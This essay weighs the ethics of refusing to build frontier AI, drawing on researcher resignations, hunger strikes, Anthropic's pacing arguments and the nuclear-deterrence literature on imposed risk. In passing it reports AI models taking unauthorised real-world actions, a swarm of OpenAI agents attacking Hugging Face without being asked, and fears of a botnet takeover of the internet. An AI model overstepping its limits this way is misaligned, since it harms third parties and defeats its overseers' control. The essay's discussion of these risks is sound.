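OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the main developers of frontier AI, do not threaten to kill anyone with it. People who refuse to work on it fear that a developer will lose control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, and that it will then kill most or all of humanity. Many expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can supervise them.

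Some people who build these systems have the same fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees worried more. Both men were working at Anthropic when they said this, so a person can evidently believe that AI might kill everyone and still help to build it. Refusers also believe that taking part would be wrong or that their work would make the catastrophe more likely, and several believe both.

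### Four kinds of refusal

Abstention from frontier AI can take four forms:

- a person declines a job at a frontier company
- a researcher who already works at one resigns
- a company stops building frontier models
- people who could found such a company decide not to.

An engineer who declines a job at a frontier AI company takes no part in the work, but hardly anyone notices. A researcher who resigns has already contributed, and the company keeps using the models she helped to train. But she can tell the public what she saw, and reporters will listen because she was there.

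A company that stopped building frontier AI would come much closer to unilateral disarmament, because it would give up something its rivals kept. Its directors would also decide for employees and investors who might disagree, which is a milder version of Reinhold Niebuhr's complaint about nations that disarm. No frontier developer has stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions in the real world, but Nolan reports that both were said to be working on more powerful models.

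Someone who decides not to found a frontier AI company, like a country that never acquires nuclear weapons, has nothing to dismantle. They have no staff to dismiss and no investors to repay. But nobody can observe how the company would have affected the AI race, so it is very hard to know whether staying out helped.

### Declining a job

People who advise engineers not to join a frontier company usually argue from the consequences. They say the company mainly produces research that makes AI more powerful, and that nobody yet knows how to control the result. The argument also applies to engineers who plan to work only on safety, because safety research often improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helped make models do what people wanted, which also made chatbots good enough to sell. A well-regarded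 safety team can also make it easier for a company to justify continuing to build frontier AI.

Some engineers hope to raise the alarm from inside. The usual reply is that a new recruit is unlikely to see the most sensitive evidence, can probably blow the whistle only once, and may wait too long for an unmistakable sign that never comes. These objections are about consequences, so anyone who advises against joining on these grounds would have to change that advice if they became convinced that safety jobs inside the companies reduced the danger.

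Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, sounds more concerned with complicity. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) wrote for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She told those at frontier companies to quit, and said that anyone who worked for one was "probably just a henchman for a supervillain megaproject". In the same sentence she said that quitting could have "some positive counterfactual impact", so she was also arguing from outcomes.

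When a reader asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left at once, Elmore answered that "almost nothing would change at the labs". She still wants them to leave, partly because they could then help persuade the public that nobody should train ever larger models before knowing it is safe. In her view, people who work at the labs, or hope to, keep quiet about the danger. In 2016 she had thought it worth trying to get safety-minded people into OpenAI. But she thinks such employees lost whatever influence they had once ChatGPT had shown how valuable the technology was, and that the companies began to influence them instead.

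Owen Cotton-Barratt, who replied to her post, thought the advice was overstated and probably harmful. He did not think people at these companies inevitably become corrupt, and he said that having worked at one can give someone a better platform for discussing the risks. Events in 2026 support his second point. Hubinger and Marks spoke bluntly while working at Anthropic, and the press paid attention. But both hold senior positions, and a junior employee might find that harder to do.

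Another reader asked why the companies pay such high salaries if these people aren't helping. Will Aldred suggested that Elmore meant they do little for safety, though they may still help build a profitable product. If that is right, a safety-minded employee contributes to the danger while doing little to reduce it.

### Resigning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he first decided to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore", and then concluded that the resignation itself could be useful. On this account, his wish not to take part was enough to make him leave, and his hope of doing some good explains why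 he did so publicly.

Coxon objected to what Anthropic's work was leading to, which he called a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He was not objecting to anything the company had already done. He said that current models posed no risk of extinction, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He accused his colleagues only of taking a terrible risk, whereas the philosophers who opposed nuclear deterrence condemned an intention to kill.

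Coxon asked less of other researchers than he had done himself. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him asking, in closing, whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving. He was hopeful that American companies would agree to slow down together, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

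By November he was also asking a company to stop part of its work. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said outside its headquarters that "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He didn't make this conditional on rivals doing the same, which suggests he would want Anthropic to refuse even if OpenAI did not. He also said that only political action would slow the companies down, so he can't have expected much from one company's refusal.

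Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his OpenAI shares. He told an audience at Stanford that they were "blood money" and that he liked money. A few days later, after people had ridiculed him, he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations. He had stopped contributing to the models when he resigned, so keeping the shares would not have made him complicit in the same way. But Elmore, when asked about investing in these companies, had objected that it ties their success to yours.

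Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, was one of two researchers who resigned in February 2026 for other reasons. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* quotes him as saying he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This reason is closer to integrity, in Bernard Williams's sense, than to complicity. He said he was proud of his work, which had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he could hardly say that by leaving he was ceasing to help with mass killing. Landymore complains in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, with some justice, that his public letter was "painfully devoid of specifics".

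Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising based on people's private conversations would give the company new ways to manipulate them, and thought it had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her objection to these outcomes was reasonable, but it did not concern the risk of killing people.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin gives a practical argument for quitting loudly. He thinks companies are afraid their staff will conclude that they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. The same argument supports employees who stay and object. It gives much less support to leaving quietly, even though a quiet resignation is enough for someone whose aim is to avoid complicity.

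### Asking a company to stop

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Neither worked for the company he was protesting against, so neither had any part in its work to give up. Like Bertrand Russell at his sit-downs, they were trying to change what other people did.

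Their demands differed much as unilateral and negotiated disarmament do. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, quotes his reason: "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing". If no company has a right to endanger his life, Anthropic doesn't gain that right because OpenAI is endangering it too. His first demand would therefore stand even if rivals were sure to continue, though his second shows he wanted them to stop too.

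Trazzi wrote in Business Insider (2025), "This isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress." He asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to commit not to release another frontier model if the other leading companies agreed to the same. In an open letter quoted by Dazed, he asked for a promise to halt development as well, if the major companies in the West and China all did the same. The broader promise would restrain DeepMind more, since a company can build a dangerous model without releasing it, but it would take effect only if Chinese companies joined. DeepMind could make either promise without ever having to stop if it knew that its rivals would continue.

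Many people inside the companies also want a collective slowdown. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Someone who signs such a letter can keep building models until everyone agrees to stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the month of the hunger strikes. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and they want an international ban. If they are right, the clean-hands objection is much weaker. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a careless company's 30 per cent. If the careful company dropped out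 and the careless one won, the danger would triple. But if the chance were 99 per cent for both, dropping out would make no difference to the danger unless the others stopped too. On this view, a company has little reason to race, and the world still needs a ban.

Soares also argues for plain speaking in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, to be much more explicit about the danger of extinction. The bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks the modest request made politicians suspicious, because people who really expected everyone to die would have asked for much more. His argument is also relevant to companies that warn of extinction while they keep building, though he doesn't ask anyone in the essay to resign.

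A company that says its product could kill everyone, and then releases a better version, invites the same suspicion. Trazzi complained of a "mismatch" between the gravity of the danger and what people were doing about it. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job makes her warning easier to believe, but this reason for refusing depends on outcomes. Soares's evidence that bluntness works is fairly thin. It is largely praise for his book, including strong praise from five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached. A friend who had helped draft the bill was impressed, but still wasn't sure that more bluntness would have worked in 2023.

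### Never founding the company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to develop AI more safely. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, quit partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He explained this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which he published on 26 November, about three months after leaving.

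Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's aims changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. At each stage, people who believed Anthropic would do more good than its competitors had a reason to keep it from falling behind.

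Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He thinks it also helped Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and that its hostility towards competitors and China made cooperation harder. He adds that its staff have a motive to think badly of their rivals, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to justify their own acceleration. Coxon had also warned against excessive fear of OpenAI and China.

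This motive is a good reason for Anthropic's employees to check their opinion of OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. Zarkesh also doesn't estimate how much slower the race would have been without Anthropic. He credits the company for its safety research and for recent sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run, and he doesn't ask it to close. He thinks it is now well placed to help the companies agree on a slower pace. He is like someone who wishes Britain had never built the bomb but wants to negotiate before giving it up. His objection is entirely about outcomes, so it would no longer apply if Anthropic turned out to have made the world safer.

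Other critics think it was wrong to found Anthropic whatever the effect. In an online dispute about the company in 2025, one of them argued that building a machine that might kill everyone is wrong for much the same reason as murder, and that it isn't made acceptable by others doing it. He compared the AI companies to political parties whose supporters want to commit genocide, and said that a country already having two such parties would not justify founding a third with wiser leaders. His opponent said he would be quite comfortable with a third such party if it made genocide less likely.

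Of all the arguments for abstaining from AI, this one comes closest to the refusal argument about nuclear weapons, including the claim that a rival's conduct doesn't make it permissible to do the same. But the critic defended his rule very differently from Elizabeth Anscombe or Germain Grisez. He said that people are bad at predicting the results of breaking moral rules, so they usually do better by keeping them. This is an argument from outcomes, and good enough evidence about a particular case could undermine it. He also allowed a possible exception for a company that loudly told the public it might be building a doomsday machine and campaigned for the government to shut down its whole industry.

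### Comparisons with nuclear weapons and conscientious objection

The critic's opponent tested the rule by applying it to nuclear weapons. He favoured mutual disarmament and promises not to use the weapons first, but the rule seemed to require countries to disarm unilaterally, which he opposed because it would leave them vulnerable. The critic largely accepted this implication. He thought that if a nuclear war really threatened human survival, a country plausibly ought to disarm unilaterally, and should at the very least campaign hard for everyone to disarm. Grisez would have demanded disarmament even if humanity was sure to survive.

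Another writer has applied conscientious objection to people who won't join the campaign against AI developers because they think technological progress is too precious to obstruct. He observed that wartime objectors earned respect by doing work as hard as a soldier's, and that some volunteered for a starvation experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944. He concluded that people who won't help slow AI down should work just as hard on technologies that make it safer. An engineer who refuses a frontier job could take the same advice, though avoiding complicity does not by itself require her to do more than refuse.

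Elmore used the nuclear comparison to argue for agreements between governments. When Cotton-Barratt doubted that the world could agree to stop, she replied that it had already made global non-proliferation treaties. He answered that AI is enormously valuable to the economy as well as to armies, so a pause would be harder to achieve than any of those treaties. The best-known, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them while they negotiated disarmament. A similar agreement on AI would let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep building frontier AI while preventing new companies from starting.

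## The case for staying at the frontier because others will not stop

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could do catastrophic harm, yet his company builds some of the most capable models. People who share his fears defend this by arguing that several companies and countries can build frontier AI, so somebody will build it no matter who abstains. They think a careful developer at the frontier can make AI less dangerous by doing safety research, setting an example and influencing the law, and that less careful developers would take its place if it left. These developers think, like Max Weber's responsible politician, that they would have to answer for what happened after they stood aside.

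### What a careful developer can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering, long before he helped found Anthropic, whether to work in AI at all. He decided that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed. He reasoned that a company that made good choices could reduce the danger from its rivals' models as well as its own.

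Amodei calls this effect on rivals a "Race to the Top", and his main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic.

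Amodei admits that a company has the most influence when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence would have a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone if a careful company stayed out. If the company stays in, it has a 40 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10 per cent risk. Otherwise a rival builds it first, with a 30 per cent risk. The overall risk falls to 22 per cent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30). If the company's example also leads rivals to cut their risk to 20 per cent, the total falls to 16 per cent. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, adding 15 points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 31 per cent, slightly worse than if it had stayed out. Shaya Zarkesh criticised Anthropic largely for this last effect.

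The case for doing safety research at the frontier is that researchers cannot study some problems anywhere else. Anthropic argued in its 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety" that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Amodei (2026) similarly says in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because working on alignment with the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. That is a good reason to study them, but it weakens the case for hurrying to build stronger ones, since researchers evidently still have plenty to learn from current models. Amodei partly accepts this, and his essay argues for slowing down.

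Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require outside testing and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Congress may well listen to a leading company when it would not listen to campaigners, but the company may also ask for weaker rules than they would. In *AI #191*, Zvi describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress, which he judged weaker than the similar FRONTIER Act.

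Any company can make this argument about its rivals. OpenAI can make it about xAI, and an American company can make it about Chinese ones. A company only has to be more careful than whoever would replace it, so the argument could be sound for every company except the least careful. Those companies would then all have a good reason to stay in a race they all thought too dangerous.

Money also makes it harder for a company to judge fairly its own argument for staying at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. A financial interest does not make the argument false, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of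 its lead, for its mission. But the argument depends on predictions about how careful the company will be and how reckless its rivals will be, and people seldom judge such things well when they stand to get rich from one answer.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He went to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he agrees with much of what refusers say about the danger. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and thinks Anthropic itself could cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that a wiser and better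 coordinated world would not yet allow any company to try to build superintelligence.

He also doesn't think that better medicine and faster economic growth justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else will otherwise build superintelligence. He adds that even this can be a bad excuse for people who mainly "want to be part of the action".

He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show the public how they misbehave, and press for regulation. He expects Anthropic to do these things more than its competitors would, though he is wary of counting on it when doing them would cripple its business. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without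 Anthropic. In a footnote he warns that one should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This matters because some of them would presumably be doing safety research somewhere else.

Carlsmith would consider working at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. He grants that an employee usually strengthens whatever the employer is doing, but thinks one person's work can have the opposite effect. In a footnote he asks whether such work might break a moral constraint and so be wrong even when it has good results. He doesn't try to settle this, and relies instead on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, such as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, are right to work there. This is the weakest part of his case. Germain Grisez told officers to stop cooperating in the nuclear threat, and probably would not have changed his mind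 if he had learned that some of them were admirable.

Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should follow the policy it would like every developer to follow. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Some philosophers think a player should hold back if the others reason in the same way, because they will then probably hold back too. Carlsmith answers that some developers intend to race regardless, so Anthropic's choice is not linked to theirs in this way. This is convincing about those developers but less so about OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in September 2026 that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

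One commenter said that Carlsmith's post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another thought he had weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or cope with his Anthropic shares losing value. A reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe.

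### When someone else may cause the same disaster

The 2025 online dispute about Anthropic centred on whether a moral rule forbids the work, a question Carlsmith left open. The critic thought a rule did forbid it. His opponent, who was also against unilateral nuclear disarmament, conceded that if only one company could cause human extinction, it would be highly reckless for that company to push ahead, because it could bring the risk to zero by stopping. Anthropic cannot do that, since other companies might kill everyone anyway, so he wanted it to do whatever would reduce the risk most. He was not sure that Anthropic was doing so, and argued only that a plan like Anthropic's could be permissible.

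The critic replied that even if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. His opponent instead compared a careful developer to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient, but the critic pointed out that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

Neither comparison fits well. Bob's murderer wants him dead, whereas Anthropic is trying not to kill anyone. The surgeon can ask the patient, but nobody has asked the billions of people whom a superintelligence might kill. Doctors do operate on unconscious patients without consent, but most of the public could be asked.

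The opponent eventually proposed an exception to the usual moral rules. He said that if a disaster may well happen anyway, and you believe you can make it less likely, it is permissible to do things that add to the danger in other ways. But you must first account for your own biases and overconfidence. A company with investors and thousands of well-paid employees will find that hard.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

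A company can guard against its own bias by deciding in advance when it will stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Three months earlier, Carlsmith had written that such voluntary policies offer limited protection because companies can revise them, especially as competition intensifies.

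The change is consistent with the argument for staying at the frontier. A company that is far ahead can pause for a while and still be ahead, whereas in a close race it would lose its place. But a close race is also when a company will be most tempted to continue without proper safeguards, so the old pledge mattered most in the situation where Anthropic no longer promises to pause.

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first depends on what others do. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would oppose even that, he thinks Anthropic should keep building whether or not its rivals stop, so their refusal to stop is not his main reason.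 Carlsmith thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, so his case for staying at the frontier depends on the claim that others will continue.

Amodei also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time. Amodei might also lack the power to keep the promise. A reader of Carlsmith's post asked whether investors would replace him. Commenters understood that as of November 2024 a trust controlled three of Anthropic's five board seats, so investors could not dismiss him on their own, though a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's rules first.

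### Slowing down together but not alone

Many developers now say they would slow down if their competitors did too. This was the idea behind "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI labs. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The software developer Simon Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

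Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. In Bertrand Russell's game of chicken, either driver could prevent the crash by swerving. An AI company is in a worse position, because even if it stops, its staff may still die in a disaster that others cause. This helps explain why developers want an agreement first. But for the same reason, staying in the race makes them no safer unless they can make the disaster less likely.

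Amodei gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three parts:

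- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first part regardless of what its rivals did. Outside evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow it down. Amodei wanted developers to slow down together, so that they could gain time without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead over China. His position resembles that of the multilateralists who wanted to reduce nuclear weapons by agreement, except that he wants to slow down rather than stop.

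By the end of November Anthropic was also slowing down slightly on its own. It had delayed a large training run by six weeks and promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI progress accelerated. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. These estimates come from his group's forecasting model and are very uncertain.

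Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead would last, so an agreement is probably necessary. A nuclear state following the same policy would stop making weapons before its rival did, but its refusal would be conditional, because it would start again if the rival didn't join in.

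Opponents of a joint slowdown sometimes treat it as a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a man proposes a mutual, enforceable pause with China and is repeatedly told that America must not pause alone. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacked the July letter in much this way, calling its proposal "unilateral technological disarmament". It argued that nobody could verify China's compliance, so only the United States would actually slow down. That is a serious objection to signing an agreement today, but it hardly counts against developing the means of verification, which would be part of what the signatories asked for.

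Alexander supports a global pause. But according to Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he opposes telling safety-minded companies, employees and countries to stop even if others carry on. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one, much of the hope of survival lies in companies that take alignment seriously. Persuading them to stop would, on his argument, leave the work to companies that don't. This version of the builders' case is more persuasive than Amodei's because it admits that the best outcome would be for everyone to stop. Zvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks a careful company has to show that its continued work makes the catastrophe less likely, and that pointing out that its rivals won't stop is not enough.

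## Whether the ban on threatening murder extends to imposing a risk

Germain Grisez thought that a missile officer at his post was prepared to commit murder, and that no reason could justify this. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is preparing to murder anyone, so a person who wants to rule out building frontier AI as firmly as Grisez ruled out nuclear deterrence needs a different objection. The obvious one is that building it puts everyone's life at risk.

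### The five steps applied to AI

The refusal argument starts from the claim that deliberately killing a city's population is wrong, whatever it prevents. An AI developer can agree with this and keep working, because it isn't trying to kill anyone. A Trident missile that killed a million people might have worked exactly as its designers intended, but the developer's staff would think something had gone horribly wrong if one of their models did the same.

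The next step in the argument is that the deterrent works only if someone is prepared to do the killing. This has no equivalent in AI. A model can write software or help find a new drug even if everyone at the company would refuse to kill. Customers would pay more for the model if they knew it was harmless.

Kavka discusses two imaginary missile defences that Gerald Dworkin used to explain the difference between intending deaths and risking them. Each can turn back half of an enemy's missiles. One sends them to targets its owner has chosen in advance, which are cities. The other can only send them back to their launch sites, which may be near cities. The same number of civilians might die either way, but Dworkin allows only the second device, because its owner does not use the danger to civilians to frighten the enemy. If the enemy moved its missiles into a desert, that owner would be content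 for the cities to be safe. An AI developer is in much the same position, since it would gladly remove the danger from its models if it knew how.

The claim that being prepared to kill is itself wrong also fails for AI as it stands, because it rests on the wrongful intentions principle and nobody building AI intends to kill. McMahan proposes replacing that principle with the claim that it is wrong, other things being equal, to *risk* doing what it would be wrong to do. He has in mind the risk that a government will one day launch its weapons on purpose, which he compares to a man with a violent temper buying a gun. Refusers fear an AI disaster that nobody at the company would have chosen, so McMahan's version doesn't cover it either, unless it can also be seriously wrong to risk killing people by accident.

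Anthony Kenny pointed out that a killer who did not intend anyone's death may still be guilty of murder if he showed a reckless disregard for human life. Lackey accepts this but argues that, although firing a small nuclear weapon on a battlefield makes an all-out nuclear war more likely, and such a war would be murderous, it does not follow that firing the small weapon is murder. By the same reasoning, training a model that makes extinction more likely isn't murder for that reason alone, though it may be a grave wrong of another kind. The critic who said in 2025 that founding Anthropic was wrong for much the same reason as murder would need a further argument.

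If it is wrong to endanger everyone, the people who order, finance and carry out the work are still complicit in that wrong. In one respect the charge fits AI researchers better than it fits shipyard workers, because a model that escaped human control might kill people without any further human decision, while a submarine kills nobody unless other people decide to fire its missiles.

The claim that a rival's conduct cannot make an act permissible holds only in part. Murder is wrong however many murders a rival is planning. But the danger that one AI company adds depends on what the other companies are doing, so their conduct helps determine whether that company is doing wrong at all.

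### Lackey's argument from risk

In 1982 Douglas Lackey condemned nuclear deterrence by comparing expected deaths. He estimated that a war between two nuclear-armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence was therefore the better policy only if a two-sided war under deterrence was less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament. If the chance of such an attack were 3 per cent, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 0.2 per cent, and Lackey did not believe it could.

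Anyone with more faith in deterrence can reject that estimate. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, makes a different objection, which concerns what a nation may do to other people. Put as a series of steps, it is roughly this:

1. Deterrence exposes people all over the world to a serious risk of being killed.
2. Most of them live in countries without nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to the risk, and they impose nothing like it in return.
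3. It is wrong to impose so large a risk on people in those conditions.
4. So deterrence is wrong, even if nobody intends those people to die and no war ever comes.

Lackey had in mind a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight and people starve in countries that took no part in the war. He counted five nations that practised deterrence in 1985, with about a third of the world's population between them.

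The argument doesn't depend on anyone intending to murder, so it can apply to frontier AI with little rewording. Jacob Coxon's complaint that AI companies are gambling with people's lives is an argument of this kind. But its first premise is more doubtful for AI, because many people doubt that an AI system could ever kill hundreds of millions of people, while nobody disputes that hydrogen bombs can.

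It also assumes that imposing a risk on someone can wrong them even if they come to no harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. On several plausible accounts, Beth has wronged Adam. Philosophers disagree about whether she has also harmed him, but Lackey's argument requires only a wrong. If he is right, and if the danger is as large as some developers say, those developers may be wronging everyone alive even if superintelligence turns out to be safe.

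### Why we may drive but may not do just anything

The standard objection to this argument is that it would forbid far too much. A woman who drives to the shops imposes a small risk of death on every pedestrian she passes, without asking them. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that we may impose some risks on people without their consent, and others only with it. Philosophers who want to allow driving but forbid more dangerous activities usually consider how large the risk is, who gains from it, whether people have agreed to it, and whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit.

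Lackey answers the objection about driving mainly by comparing the number of deaths. Suppose a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 other people a year. Drivers would take 10,000 years to kill 200 million. So deterrence is the smaller risk only if it can last longer than that without a catastrophe, and Lackey asks whether anyone can honestly believe it will.

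A rule that limits only the risk of each act would let a company take a large risk in small steps. Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a company releases ten models, each with a 1 per cent chance. The rule allows every release, but together they carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). A sensible rule would have to limit the total risk from the company's whole programme, and perhaps from the whole industry.

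Driving is also fairly reciprocal. A Jotwell review of John Oberdiek's work on risk points out that people both impose and bear risks when they drive or even walk down the street. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued that imposing a risk is fair only when it is reciprocal. Lackey adds that countries without nuclear weapons can't return the risk, and that the nuclear powers are doing all they can to keep it that way. Most people can't return the risk from frontier AI either. The developers would die in the catastrophe too, but we don't excuse drunk driving on the grounds that the driver also endangers himself.

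AI spreads its benefits more widely than nuclear weapons do. A farmer in Kenya gains nothing obvious from Trident, but she might gain a great deal from a malaria drug that an AI system helped to design. Kavka thinks it would be too strict to require that everyone at risk benefit overall. We allow private cars without first showing that people who don't drive benefit overall, and we quarantine infectious patients who may only lose by it. He thinks it is enough if the gains to some people sufficiently outweigh the losses to others. On that view, frontier AI could be justified even to people who never use it, but only if its benefits were large enough to outweigh a chance of everyone's death.

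Hardly anyone has consented to the risk of extinction from frontier AI. Paying for a chatbot does not amount to consent, and the risk also falls on people who have never paid for one. A legislature can accept risks for its citizens, as it does when it sets a speed limit, but the American Congress cannot accept them for people in Brazil. McCarthy says that, at least in some cases, a person who imposes a risk must compensate anyone who is harmed as a result. Drivers buy insurance for this purpose, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate.

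Many drivers have no other practical way to get to work, whereas AI developers could probably deliver most of their benefits more slowly. Dario Amodei argued for slowing down in September 2026 and promised that "progress will still seem fast", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. If he is right, the benefits can't justify the present pace, and a developer would have to argue instead that something worse would happen if it slowed down alone.

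### Multiplying the stated probabilities

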